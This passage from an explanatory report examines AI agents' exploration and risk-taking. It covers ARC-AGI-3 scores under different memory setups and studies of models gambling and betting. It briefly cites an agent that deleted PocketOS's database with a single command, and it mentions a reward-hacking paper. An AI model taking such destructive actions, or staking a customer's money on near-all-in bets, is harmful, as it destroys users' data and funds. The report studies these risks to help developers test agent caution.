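The fastest progress has been on the benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of simple video games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking on squares. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. The Decoder later reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach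 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this was also on an adapted setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. Park and colleagues found a large effect of memory too, when they gave agents an organised record of the squares and tasks they had seen:

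| Test and model | Score with basic memory | Score with better memory |
|---|---|---|
| Maps, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% |
| Maps, GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A developer who sees an agent explore badly should therefore check what it can remember before blaming the model.

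GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the adapted setup and maximum effort. But ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals. An agent can often learn what a button does by pressing it once, but one failed repair may just be bad luck. Success in these games therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid settling too early on the worse of two unreliable peers.

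Mistakes in the games also do no harm beyond wasted moves, and some games have an Undo button. *ARC-AGI-3* treats taking fewer actions as a sign of lower risk, because it means less exposure to hazards. This doesn't hold in systems where some actions can do far more harm than others. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with one command, so it would have scored better on this measure than an agent that looked up the volume first.

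### Do models respond to the price of an error?

These experiments provide the least evidence on whether agents become more careful when errors are penalized more heavily. The planet, delegation and map tests never vary the penalty for an error. Ding and colleagues varied the penalties in their data-file task, but a small model adjusted to them only when it had explicit probabilities. Two comparisons with people also provide some evidence, though both tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

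Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people repeated choices with rare large gains or losses. In one task, a safe option always gave 0 points, and a gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The people and models saw the results of both options whichever one they chose, so they could learn about the gamble without choosing it. People still gambled 71% of the time, and the models gambled 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its past results.

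After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble for one round and then returned to it. Always choosing the option that paid more in the previous round would mean gambling about 90% of the time. That rule matched 98% of GPT-4o mini's choices when every prompt included the full record of past results. So an agent can have a complete record of its past losses and still act almost entirely on the latest result.

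In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people. One task involved four decks of cards, two of which paid more at first but left players worse off in the long run because of occasional penalties. All five models learned to avoid the bad decks better than people did.

In another task, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet a share of their points on the colour of the one that hid a coin. People bet around a quarter of their points when the split was six to four, and much more when the odds improved. All the models adjusted their bets less than people did. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, and they had the highest scores.

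Large bets make sense for maximising the expected score, because any bet on the likelier colour gains on average. They would be dangerous with money that someone needed to keep. Suppose a player starts with $1,000, bets 90% of what is left each time at six-to-four odds, and wins six rounds out of ten. The player ends up with

$1,000 × 1.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ = $4.70

while someone who bets 25% each time ends up with about $1,207. A model that does well at maximising points may therefore still be a poor judge of risks that could ruin a customer.

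A large penalty also can't deter an agent that doesn't recognise the danger. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a simulated agent that went around a block of lava, miscounted its column and stepped into the lava, which ended the run with a 51-point penalty.

A developer can test more directly whether an agent responds to how much harm an error would do. They could give it the same failed job in two sandboxes, one with a working backup and one without, and count how often it checks before running a repair that might overwrite data. If it checks no more often without the backup, it isn't taking the greater harm into account.
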